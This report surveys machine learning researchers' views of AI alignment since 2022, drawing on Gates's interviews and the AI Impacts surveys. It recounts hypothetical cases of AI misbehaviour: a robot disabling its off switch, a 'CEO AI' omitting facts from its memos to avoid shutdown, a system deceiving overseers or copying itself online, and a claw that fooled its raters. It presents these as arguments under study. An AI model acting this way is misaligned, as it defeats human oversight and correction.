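# How machine learning researchers responded to AI alignment research and its funding since 2022

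## What alignment research is and where it stood among machine learning researchers in 2022

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their designers or users intend. It developed largely outside machine learning, the field in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, and for most of two decades machine learning researchers did little work on it. Since 2022 alignment has become a regular topic at their main conferences, and governments and companies now fund it alongside the few philanthropists who once provided most of its money. Those researchers' views of the change are hard to establish, partly because people conflate having heard of alignment, thinking it important, fearing human extinction, and working on it.

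### The machine learning community and its conferences

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences rather than in journals. The best-known general conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). "The machine learning community" here means the people in universities and companies who publish at or review for these and similar venues.

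Authors submit a full paper by a fixed deadline. Several reviewers, mostly authors themselves, score it, and an area chair weighs their reviews before the organisers decide. NeurIPS accepted 2,334 of 9,122 submissions in 2021, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). In 2025 its main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The acceptance rate stayed at about a quarter while the number of submissions more than doubled.

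Researchers' careers depend heavily on getting into that quarter. *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning* (Sodhani, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2020), which summarizes discussions at a NeurIPS workshop, observes that the number of accepted papers determines whether professors get tenure, when students graduate and what jobs they can hope for. Companies also hire at the conferences. A researcher quoted in *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) compared the big ones to industry fairs where every large company has a recruiting stand. Accepted papers affect grants less directly, since the panels that award them include many people from the same community, who read applicants' publication lists. A doctoral student who picks a subject that reviewers regard as not really machine learning may therefore finish with no papers, and a sensible supervisor will warn them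 of this early.

Peer review is also inconsistent. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisited an experiment they ran as chairs of NeurIPS 2014, in which about a tenth of the submissions went to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. After correction for harsh and lenient reviewers, roughly half the variation in scores came from opinions that the other reviewers did not share. Cortes and Lawrence point out that this kind of variation can keep a committee from rejecting one type of paper every time. But it also means that the fate of a paper on an unfamiliar topic depends heavily on whether its three or four reviewers happen to find the question worth asking, so a handful of rejected alignment papers is weak evidence of hostility.

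Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the community should put less weight on top conference papers when judging individuals. Few seem to have followed this advice. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that AI faculty had doubled their yearly output within a decade, to more than 4.5 papers each, and described heavy pressure on doctoral students to publish at the top venues.

### Alignment, AI safety and existential risk

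Definitions of alignment differ mainly over whose wishes count. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes the problem as ensuring that AI systems pursue goals that match human values or interests. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be one person, an institution or humanity as a whole. By the second definition, a chatbot that writes spam on its owner's instructions is aligned with its owner, though it is hardly aligned at all by the first. The definition at the start of this section is closer to the second because it refers to designers and users.

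AI safety is the wider field of reducing harm from AI systems, and it has no agreed boundary. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks AI research, counts any work focused on making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real-world use. ETO calls this definition broad by design. It includes work on biased data, explainability and adversarial inputs (inputs altered to fool a model) as well as alignment, but excludes most work on privacy. Burden and colleagues write instead about "AI existential safety", which covers only dangers on the scale of human extinction. A study of how stickers on a road sign fool a car's camera is safety research under ETO's definition but probably not under the narrower one, so a count of "safety papers" is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

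Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that the wish to avoid such large-scale risks motivates much of alignment research. But the definition of alignment does not require this motive, and the distinction matters for much of what follows.

### Why a system might not do what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the main AI textbook, gave the best-known short statement of the problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He argued that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it sets will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the result may be very bad. He summarised this as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

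In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh remarked that anyone on the street would say a self-driving car should avoid collisions. Suppose the engineers make that the whole objective, so that distance travelled doesn't count. Every kilometre adds a little risk, so the best distance is zero and the car stays parked. The engineers can add a reward for distance, but the objective still omits passenger comfort and the speed limit. The "often" in Russell's statement is needed because a neglected variable runs to an extreme only if moving it helps the objective and the optimiser is good enough to find that out.

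The second argument is that a system with almost any goal has reason to avoid shutdown and gain resources. Steve Omohundro described such "drives", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea under the name instrumental convergence. Russell's version is that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead. Suppose a robot's program scores actions only by the probability that the coffee arrives, and there is a 10% chance that somebody switches the robot off on the way. The coffee arrives with probability 0.9 if the robot leaves the switch alone and close to 1 if it disables the switch first, so the program chooses to disable it, although no one gave it a goal about its own survival. The same reasoning applies to nearly any other task.

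Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown does not obviously help. Burden and colleagues recount that Nate Soares and co-workers found that the system resists the button if the reward is too small, and has an incentive to make its overseers press it if the reward is too large. Ngo and colleagues describe a formal version of the general argument, in which Alexander Turner and co-workers defined the "power" of a state as its average value across a wide range of reward functions. Turner's group proved that, in a wide class of environments, optimal policies for randomly chosen reward functions tend to move towards high-power states.

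This applies to real systems only to the extent that they resemble the planner in the example. Developers do not choose reward functions at random, and trained networks are not optimal. Burden and colleagues note that humans do not obviously maximise any utility function, so human-level intelligence does not require doing so. Ngo and colleagues concede that the coffee robot needs to survive only until it has delivered the coffee, but they worry about goals that cover long periods and many situations, which they expect to become more common as training improves. In 2022 a machine learning researcher could therefore accept Russell's point, perhaps after seeing a badly chosen reward ruin an experiment, and still regard the argument about shutdown as speculation about machines that did not exist.

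### Preference training

A problem with language models made alignment useful to people who had no interest in either argument. Developers first train such a model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. The trained model holds a lot of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. Given one question, it may well write three more, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

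Preference training means training a language model on human judgements of its answers, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model produces two answers, A and B, to the same request, and a person marks the better one. The developers use many such comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. They usually fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers with higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

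OpenAI's InstructGPT, from early 2022, showed what this could do. Ngo and colleagues note that after training on instructions in English, it also followed instructions in French. Anyone building a language model for customers needed something similar, and Krueger (2026) recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that this practical use finally drew other researchers to alignment. The essay *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance AI capabilities that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning. Even if that claim is too strong, researchers' opinions of alignment are hard to measure, because a researcher may publish on "alignment" purely to make a product work better.

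Russell's problem also arises in preference training. In an early experiment that Ngo and colleagues cite, people rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the people watching, so they rated it highly. Ngo and colleagues call RLHF the cornerstone of aligning current models but argue that it will encourage dangerous properties in later ones.

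### The position at the start of 2022

Alignment was a very small field in 2022. Even a year or so later, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* put it at about 300 researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 in machine learning. *Timeline of AI safety* lists Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund as the field's active funders in 2020. For 2021, it records three new organisations: the company Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research. In this report, safety organisations are the institutes, training programmes, company safety teams and funders dedicated to AI safety, including those above. Outside researchers are machine learning researchers with no tie to any safety organisation.

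Alignment researchers also had their own places to publish, chiefly the web forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, authors must win the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and a job in alignment is not enough. The same article repeats three reasons that alignment researchers outside universities gave in 2023 for staying away from machine learning venues: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write the papers, and they were too busy. Outside researchers whose careers depended on peer review would not have found these reasons convincing. Academics had long dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

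They had some intellectual grounds for this. Ngo and colleagues, who wanted to persuade the community, admitted that most earlier writing on the danger relied on abstract concepts from classical AI, and that the writing on deep learning was very informal and engaged little with the technical literature. From the other side, *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) offered reasons why practitioners "by and large ignore" alignment. One was that the literature mixed up two types of catastrophe, "strategic" and "agnostic". By the paper's definitions, only strategic catastrophes were a safety problem, and it set out to prove that the overwhelming majority of deployed systems could produce only agnostic ones.

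Some safety researchers did write for machine learning conferences, and they adapted their case to that audience. Krueger recalls that the first AI safety workshop at a top machine learning conference was in 2016. Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt later wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) for academics. Hendrycks has since explained that many of them would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. In a follow-up for readers who already cared about that risk, he and a co-author covered many of the same topics and explained how they related to it. The machine learning community already knew about adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to fool a model. Hendrycks and his co-author thought honesty research was easy to promote. It includes looking inside a model for signs that its output contradicts its internal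 representations, so a reviewer could see it as interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally. Only a handful of people worked on making systems averse to gaining power, the topic closest to the argument about instrumental incentives. By 2022, an outside researcher could therefore have read, reviewed or even written safety papers without encountering the reasons others valued them.

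### Four things to keep apart

Ana, a hypothetical researcher, trains reward models for a company's customer-service chatbot. She knows the term "alignment" from her team's name and works on alignment full time. She doesn't think it especially important, would rather see the money spent on making hardware cheaper, and thinks there is almost no chance that AI will cause human extinction. A count of alignment authors would include her among the field's recruits, even though her answer to a survey question about extinction would class her as a sceptic.

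Now suppose Ana reads Bostrom, comes to believe that the chance of extinction is 10%, and decides that alignment matters more than anything else in computer science. The same month, she takes a university post where her grant pays for work on protein structure, so she stops working on alignment even though she is more afraid and thinks the problem is more important than before. She might also think the problem is vital but the existing research on it is worthless, so if she calls alignment "important", we would still need to ask whether she means the problem or the research.

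Several kinds of evidence show how researchers responded to alignment, and each covers a different part of that response. Interviews show how people reason about the arguments, but only the few who agree to talk. Surveys reach thousands, but their results depend on how the questions are worded and who chooses to answer. First-hand accounts describe reviews and conference conversations, usually from the perspective of people who already cared about safety. Open letters and public objections show what prominent researchers will support or oppose publicly. Counts of papers measure how much work was published, but depend on what the counter includes as "safety". Funding records show what funders wanted and could pay for. Applications in response to a call for proposals, a funder's public invitation to apply for grants on stated topics, come closest to showing who would work on alignment if paid,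 but they don't show whether the applicants think it is important.

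## Interviews with 97 researchers in early 2022

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers on Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates presented two arguments, one about systems that don't do what their designers intend and one about systems that avoid shutdown, and debated the researchers' replies. Gates also asked many of them whether they would work on alignment. Eighty-three agreed to make anonymised transcripts of their interviews public.

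### Who took part

According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 of the researchers at random from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. Gates later recalled a response rate usually below 5%, which implies more than 1,800 invitations for those 92 interviews. Gates thought the low rate had favoured friendly, sociable people with time to spare, who wanted to discuss their work, to help, or to earn the fee. The invitation asked about the benefits and risks of AI and did not mention safety, so an existing interest in safety probably had less effect on who replied than it would have had with a more candid title.

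Of the 97 researchers interviewed, 87 were men and 38 were doctoral students, the largest group. The median age, estimated from graduation dates, was about 30. Fifty-seven worked in the United States, and about two thirds of the 97 worked only in universities. Three already did alignment research.

The interviews took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and before several large models from April and May 2022 that Gates thought had strengthened the case for expecting general AI soon. Researchers who said that current methods would never lead to general AI were judging those methods by GPT-3.

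### How Gates put the arguments

Gates first asked when, if ever, AI would be capable enough to replace humans in all current jobs, including those of a scientist or a chief executive. Gates called this "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, and defined it loosely. Gates then asked about an imaginary "CEO AI" whose owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money, and explained that nobody knows how to turn human values into mathematics that a system can optimise. The first argument was that highly intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended them to", and that this is dangerous.

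In the second argument, the CEO AI needs human approval for its plans and must summarise each one in a one-page memo. It notices that people shut it down when the memo contains certain facts, so it leaves those facts out, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Gates asked the researchers what they thought of the claim that such systems have an incentive to stop people from switching them off or limiting them, and that this too is dangerous.

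In a talk at Stanford that June, Gates (2022) described the conversations as dialogues, often with a healthy back-and-forth. Gates usually had a reply when researchers objected. This format is good for finding out whether someone has a second reason after the first one fails, but poor for measuring opinion, because people may concede more to a polite interviewer who is paying them than they would on an anonymous form.

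The analysts then tagged each interviewee's statements with short labels. One analyst did most of the tagging, with help from Gates. They could see whose transcript they were reading, and Gates did not systematically check the tags. The team also had an interest in the outcome. Gates belonged to the alignment community, the AI Safety Field-Building Hub supported the analysis, and the team wrote in *AI Risk Discussions website* that they wanted a site people could forward to technical AI researchers. They published most of the transcripts, so others can redo the tagging for those interviews.

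### What they had heard of and what they accepted

Among the researchers, 76% had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment, though Gates explained that people who knew the term "alignment" could not necessarily define it. Of the 55 who called the first argument valid at some point, 30 had never heard of alignment. In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), one of the anonymised transcripts, a computational neuroscientist answers "I completely agree" to the first argument but, a few minutes later, has no idea what alignment is.

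Of the 97 researchers, 73 said at some point in the interview that AGI would arrive. Of those, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% after more than 200 years, while 28% gave a very wide range (some people gave more than one answer). Another 21 said only that AGI would never happen. Their most common reason was that they couldn't see it coming from current progress.

Researchers were split on both arguments, and the exact split depends on how answers are counted, because many people changed their minds or hedged during the conversation. The analysts counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it. By that rule, 55 of the 95 people who responded to the first argument (58%) accepted it. But 58 people called the same argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both. Counting anyone who ever said "invalid" as rejecting the argument would leave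 at most 37 people (39%) accepting it. For the argument about shutdown, the analysts' rule gives 55 of 91 (60%) and the opposite rule gives at most 40 (44%).

Gates's impression in June was that researchers had been much less willing to accept the second argument than the first, partly because it implied real danger. The final tags show no such difference. Either the impression or the tagging is wrong, so these percentages are reliable only as evidence that both camps were large.

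### The objections

The transcripts are more useful as a catalogue of reasons. Severin Field later drew the statements for a survey from them.

A common reply to the first argument was that the normal course of AI development would solve the problem. The analysts warned that this tag covered a very mixed set of answers, but the basic idea is that, as in the rest of engineering, a product that does the wrong thing doesn't sell, so its makers fix it. The neuroscientist expected something similar with research into how networks work, saying that companies neglected it because small performance gains were "what's getting paid right now", but that "once you hit a wall, things come back to interpretability". A commenter on Gates's post of the first transcripts doubted this, arguing that when a method gets stuck, progress normally comes from a side branch that never had the problem.

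Normal development would be enough only if misalignment showed up as a commercial defect before it became dangerous, and if the repairs kept working as systems improved. Companies adopted preference training to make their products useful, which is good evidence that the first condition can be met. It is less reassuring about failures that customers can't see, since a claw that only appears to hold the ball still gets a good rating. Gates doubted that the goals of the companies building these systems would lead them all the way to alignment with human values.

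Other researchers argued that misaligned AI might be no worse than misaligned people, since people have always pursued goals that conflict with their neighbours' interests and society copes. This argument holds if an AI system has about as much power as a person and fails in ways that existing institutions can recognise. Gates replied that most people have little power, while a very advanced system might have a great deal, and that humans share a biology and much of their culture, while an AI could have far stranger values. Gates added that people build AI systems and so have a chance to align them. That is a reason to try, but it does not show that AI is more dangerous than people. The comparison is also only partly reassuring, because some misaligned people have led countries.

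Several expected testing to catch the problem before release. Engineers handle most faults this way, assuming only that a system will behave in use as it did in the tests. The neuroscientist, who did not make this objection, gave a reason to doubt that assumption even for the image recognition tools of 2022, which "break down in very obvious places" outside the conditions people built them for. After an ordinary failure of this kind, developers can withdraw the system and try again. Gates answered that a system with an incentive to avoid shutdown might not let them, which would leave only one attempt. This answer depends on the second argument, so someone who accepts the first but rejects the second can reasonably go on trusting trial and error.

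The most common objections to the second argument were that nobody would write the objective that way and that there would be oversight. The neuroscientist found it "pretty ridiculous" that a company would tell its robot chief executive to maximise profit when it could maximise the happiness of its staff or of the population. But a system that maximises happiness also produces less of it when switched off, so most of the argument still applies. To answer it, the objective would have to remove the incentive to avoid shutdown. Gates mentioned research on systems that are uncertain about their goals and so have reason to ask people what they want, but the work on rewarding a robot for accepting shutdown, described in the previous section, shows that such an objective is hard to write. The neuroscientist seemed to see the difficulty. They had already called it "very dubious" that a society or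 even a company could agree on an objective, and they later said that simple objectives have pathological consequences in large systems.

Some researchers imagined oversight in which people approved the system's decisions or other AI systems monitored it, and some thought people could always physically stop the machine. These safeguards would work only if overseers understood what they were approving, the monitoring systems were themselves reliable, and people could still reach the off switch. Gates was keen on oversight but objected that a system that reasoned better than its overseers might deceive them, or copy itself to the internet before anyone reached the switch. Both objections assume a system far more capable than any that existed, and Gates acknowledged that systems at the time showed no such abilities.

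Another group said that perfect alignment isn't needed. Gates probably invited this objection more than any other, because he repeatedly contrasted "perfectly aligned" AI with AI that has an incentive to act against humans, and said little about cases in between. The objection holds if small errors in a system's goals cause only small harms. Russell's point about neglected variables is that such errors often cause large harms. Much depends, though, on whether anyone can correct the system along the way.

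Some interviewees questioned the priority given to AI risk more than the arguments for it. Seventeen were more worried about misuse, and 11 thought AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interview period, and Gates thought this had affected some answers. When asked what might make society collapse, the neuroscientist said that "climate change, pandemic or nuclear war are much more likely" than AI. Someone with this view can still think alignment deserves far more work than it gets, because the view doesn't account for how many people already work on each risk.

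Seven researchers said they would need to know what type of AGI was coming before they could make it safe, and others thought the failures of future systems were hard to predict so far in advance. Gates was somewhat sympathetic, because people who worried about AI in the 1950s knew nothing about deep learning and could hardly have made much progress. This disagreement is mostly about timelines, since waiting is sensible if AGI is 300 years off but could leave too little time if it is 20 years off.

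### Who would work on alignment

Only 55 of the 97 researchers gave some answer about working on alignment, and 13 of them were potentially interested (24% of those who answered, 13% of everyone interviewed). The 24% probably overstates interest across the whole group, because Gates tended to skip the question with people who thought AGI would never happen or who rejected the arguments, to spare them frustration. Gates also asked it more often in later interviews.

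Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, classified 3 respondents as already working on alignment, 13 as interested and 35 as "no". The remaining few fit none of these categories. At least five of the 35 had said yes, but they meant ordinary safety research on current systems, and the analysts counted them as "no" because the question was about advanced AI.

Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more about the problem, or have a specific research question or some incentive, before working on it. Some told Gates that the field did not yet have well-defined questions. A doctoral student can start work with a dataset and a measure of success, but can't do much with a general instruction to prevent a catastrophe. One researcher had already tried long-term safety work and found it depressing, partly because of a lack of colleagues.

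Those who declined mostly had other interests, skills or duties. Some wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems first, and some felt too far from the forefront of AI to be useful. The neuroscientist said that their field did not seem to contribute to the danger, that they would need evidence the danger was close, and that they had their "own interests and priorities". They also thought people who understand the algorithms had some duty to act if problems arose, and described alignment as "something to get to eventually". Gates answered that they did not do technical safety work either.

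Researchers who accepted the first argument were about as likely to be interested in alignment work, or already doing it, as those who had not accepted it. Among people who answered both questions, 9 of the 37 who accepted the argument were interested and another 3 already did alignment work, 32% in total. Of the 13 who had not accepted it, 4 (31%) were interested. Gates chose which sceptics to ask, so the 13 may have been unusually open-minded, but the result fits the reasons people gave. Gates came to think that many had taken the question to be whether they had enough freedom to add a related project to their existing research.

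### Whether a researcher's traits predict interest

Gates also examined whether information on a researcher's web page could predict how a conversation about alignment would go. The clearest pattern was that researchers at higher-ranked universities more often accepted both arguments. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.37 across 67 people (p = 0.002), and is negative because the best university has rank 1. People who accepted both arguments also had a higher average h-index, the largest number *h* for which a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each.

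Researchers in reinforcement learning and statistical inference tended to be more sympathetic, and those in computer vision and optimisation less interested, though Gates called the data on subfields chaotic and did not trust most of it. People who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were slightly more sympathetic. Researchers were rarely concerned unless they expected AGI, and those who expected it sooner were more interested in alignment research. Sympathy varied little with age or between university and industry. However, *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights*, which used answers from a much larger survey, found more sympathy among researchers with five years' experience or less.

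Most of these patterns could be noise. The analysts tested more than 350 pairings of a personal trait with an answer, and did so twice, classifying subfields differently each time. Chance alone would make about 18 pairings in each version look significant at the usual 5% level. The analysts found 17 in one version and 26 in the other, and did not correct for the number of tests. The link with university rank is among the strongest, but a p-value of 0.002 is not very surprising among so many tests.

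### The follow-up

On 29 July 2022, about five months after most of the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the participants and 82 replied. Forty-two (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work. The high response rate leaves little room for nonresponse bias in this follow-up. But participants were answering the person who had interviewed them, and there was no comparison group.

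People who had accepted the first argument were less likely to report a lasting effect (45% of 47) than the others were (60% of 35), so a lasting effect didn't necessarily mean agreement. The best predictor of a lasting effect was whether people had said at the end of the interview that they had changed their mind about something. Of the 58 who answered that question, 24 said they had, though Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to say yes.

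None of the 12 who took new action had said in the interview that they were interested in alignment research. Seven had declined and five had given no clear answer. Eleven of the 13 interested researchers replied to the email, and all 11 reported doing nothing new. If they had acted at the same rate as those who declined, about three would have done something. The numbers are small, and Gates did not know what most of the new actions were, but saying they were interested in these interviews was evidently a poor predictor of what researchers would do in the next five months.

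## The repeated AI Impacts surveys of conference authors

Gates's interviews are good evidence of researchers' reasons but give only rough percentages. The main source of percentages is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley. Katja Grace has led several rounds since 2016, each asking conference authors nearly identical questions. In the headline result, the median respondent gave AI about a 5% chance of causing an outcome as bad as human extinction. But each round also included four questions about safety research, which are better evidence of what machine learning researchers thought of alignment.

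### Three rounds, and a fourth without results

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round, which contacted 1,634 authors from the 2015 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and received 352 responses (21%). *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) reports the second, which ran from June to August 2022 and received responses from 738 of about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences (17%). AI Impacts invited only a random half of the authors this time, because another survey team was writing to the other half.

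*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) extended the survey to six venues in October 2023, adding ICLR, two broader AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The team found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample, so the new venues probably did not change the results much.

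Respondents received $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. The team had first offered the money to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team decided to pay everyone. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

Each respondent saw only part of the questionnaire. Software assigned most questions to a random subset of respondents, which kept the survey short and let the team test different wordings on comparable groups. Only 1,329 of the 2,778 respondents answered the question about prioritising safety research, because the others weren't asked it.

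The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results of the 2023 round in October 2025, so citing them as 2025 opinion misdates them by two years. Grace ran a fourth round in 2024. In October 2025 she wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the results were coming soon, but none seem to have appeared since, so the 2023 answers are the latest available. Respondents gave those answers less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

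*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate survey from 2019 that is useful mainly as history. The respondents were 524 of 2,652 authors who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018. The median respondent gave "extremely bad" long-run outcomes a 2% chance and "extremely good" ones 20%. The 2% is lower than AI Impacts found before or afterwards, but Zhang's team had reworded many questions and changed the definition of the technology, so it isn't good evidence that researchers were less worried in 2019. The survey does suggest that well before ChatGPT, the typical author at these conferences expected advanced AI to do more good than harm but did not rule out catastrophe.

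### Support for safety research

AI Impacts asked respondents how much society should "prioritize AI safety research", relative to how much it does now. It defined such research as any AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" instead of improving their capabilities. Its examples were work on interpretability, long-term existential risks, formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) and policies to maximise the public benefits of AI. Half the 2023 respondents also saw an example about reducing bias, which made no detectable difference to their answers.

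The other three questions came after a passage from Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*, the 2014 essay with the line about getting exactly what you ask for. AI Impacts asked whether the argument "points at an important problem", and how valuable the problem is to work on today and how hard it is, compared with other problems in AI. The table gives the answers from the original 2016 results, the 2022 results page and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

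| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society should prioritise AI safety research more or much more | 49% | 69% | 70% |
| Russell's problem is not real or not important | 30% | 18% | 14% |
| It is moderately important | 31% | 24% | 32% |
| It is very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| It is among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| It is harder or much harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% | 57% |
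| It is more or much more valuable to work on today | 8% | 27% | 31% |
| It is as valuable to work on today | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| It is less or much less valuable to work on today | 63% | 40% | 30% |

Different publications give slightly different figures for the first row. The 2017 paper gives 48% for 2016, and the 2025 article gives 68% for 2022. These differences are much smaller than the rise of about 20 points between the first two rounds. Only 167 people answered this question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, so chance could easily move either figure by several points, but it is very unlikely to move one by 20.

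The 2022 survey closed on 3 August, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rise in support for more safety research therefore can't have been a response to the public excitement about chatbots or the open letters on AI risk, which came later. Support barely moved in the following year, even though respondents came to expect "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) sooner. HLMI means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the date by which respondents gave it a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047.

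Respondents may have come to want more safety research even if their answers stayed the same, because the question asks about priority relative to the current level, which was probably rising. Someone who wanted twice as much in both 2016 and 2023 would have given the same answer each time but wanted more in total in 2023. The reverse is also possible, since respondents may have had little idea how much safety research there was in either year.

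The definition of safety research is also very broad, and it doesn't include the word "alignment". The 70% would include a researcher who wants more formal verification and thinks alignment is a waste of time. It would also include one who wants more policy research on the benefits of AI, which is not obviously about risk. The question was about what "society" should prioritise and didn't mention any cost, so respondents could answer "more" without taking a grant away from anyone, including themselves.

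The questions on Russell's problem are closer to alignment. In the January 2024 preprint of the article, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) called it "the alignment problem". They changed this in the journal version to Russell's "description of a key concern", which is more accurate. The passage includes the two arguments that Gates kept separate, one about objectives and one about shutdown, and a respondent might have agreed with only the first. Another part of the 2023 survey gives some sign of this. About 650 people judged how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits, and taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median below an even chance.

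Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents choosing either of the top two importance ratings fell from 58% to 54%, which could easily be chance. The share choosing the highest rating fell from 21% to 13%. AI Impacts did not publish how many people answered this question in 2022, but if the number was close to the 263 who answered the one on priorities, the eight-point fall is probably too big to be chance. The share who thought the problem unreal or unimportant also fell, so answers moved towards the middle rather than towards dismissal.

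Some of this may reflect who finished the survey. Only 73% of respondents reached the end in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023. If those most interested in the subject were more likely to finish in 2022, they may have raised the share choosing the highest rating that year. Either way, the 2023 ratings were well above those of 2016, when 39% chose one of the top two.

### Important, hard, and no more valuable to work on

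In 2023, 54% of respondents called Russell's problem at least very important and 57% called it harder than other problems in AI, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today. These answers are compatible, because a problem can be important without being more valuable to work on now than other problems.

This is partly because the questions use different scales. Respondents can call any number of problems "very important", since only the highest rating involves comparing a problem with the rest of the field. But to call a problem more valuable to work on, they have to rank it above other problems in AI. Someone who thinks robustness, bias, energy use and alignment are all very important can reasonably say that alignment is as valuable to work on as the others, and 39% gave that answer.

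Difficulty also matters, because it affects how much work on a problem achieves. Suppose a solution to alignment would be worth 100 units and a solution to robotic grasping 5. If a year of one person's work raises the chance of solving alignment by 1 in 10,000 and the chance of solving grasping by 1 in 100, the year is worth 0.01 units in alignment and 0.05 in grasping. Grasping is the better use of the year, although alignment is 20 times as important. So a researcher who says that alignment is important and very hard may be explaining why they don't work on it.

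The same reasoning can favour alignment. In a field with very few people, the easier discoveries are often still available, so one more researcher may achieve a lot. AI Impacts did not ask respondents how many people they thought worked on the problem or how much progress another researcher would make, so it is impossible to tell whether they had considered this.

The question also included the word "today", and anyone who first wanted to know what kind of AGI was coming, as some of Gates's interviewees did, would naturally put the work off. But expected dates don't explain the trend very well, because the forecast for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, while the share calling Russell's problem less valuable to work on fell from 63% to 40%. A likelier reason is that by 2022 researchers could experiment on language models that visibly did not do what people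 asked, and preference training had shown that such work could succeed. This is a guess, since AI Impacts did not ask people for their reasons.

The summary that respondents "did not generally" think the problem more valuable to work on is correct but understates the change. In 2016, respondents who thought it less valuable than other problems outnumbered those who thought it more valuable by more than seven to one, but by 2023 the two groups were equal. If 31% of the machine learning community thought it more valuable, that would be tens of thousands of people, while only a few hundred worked on alignment at about that time. Even if the survey overstates the share several times over, most researchers who held this view were working on something else.

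Although respondents favored more safety research, they were split on the speed of AI progress. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster progress. False information such as deepfakes ranked first among 11 scenarios, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern. Misalignment, in the form of a catastrophe caused by a powerful system with badly set goals, ranked seventh by the share who called it an extreme concern.

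### The chance of extinction

AI Impacts asked about catastrophe in four ways in 2023. Nearly all respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, assuming it would exist at some point. They gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Respondents then received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% when the question was about future AI advances causing this outcome, 5% when it was about them causing it within 100 years, and 10% when it was about human inability to control future advanced AI causing it.

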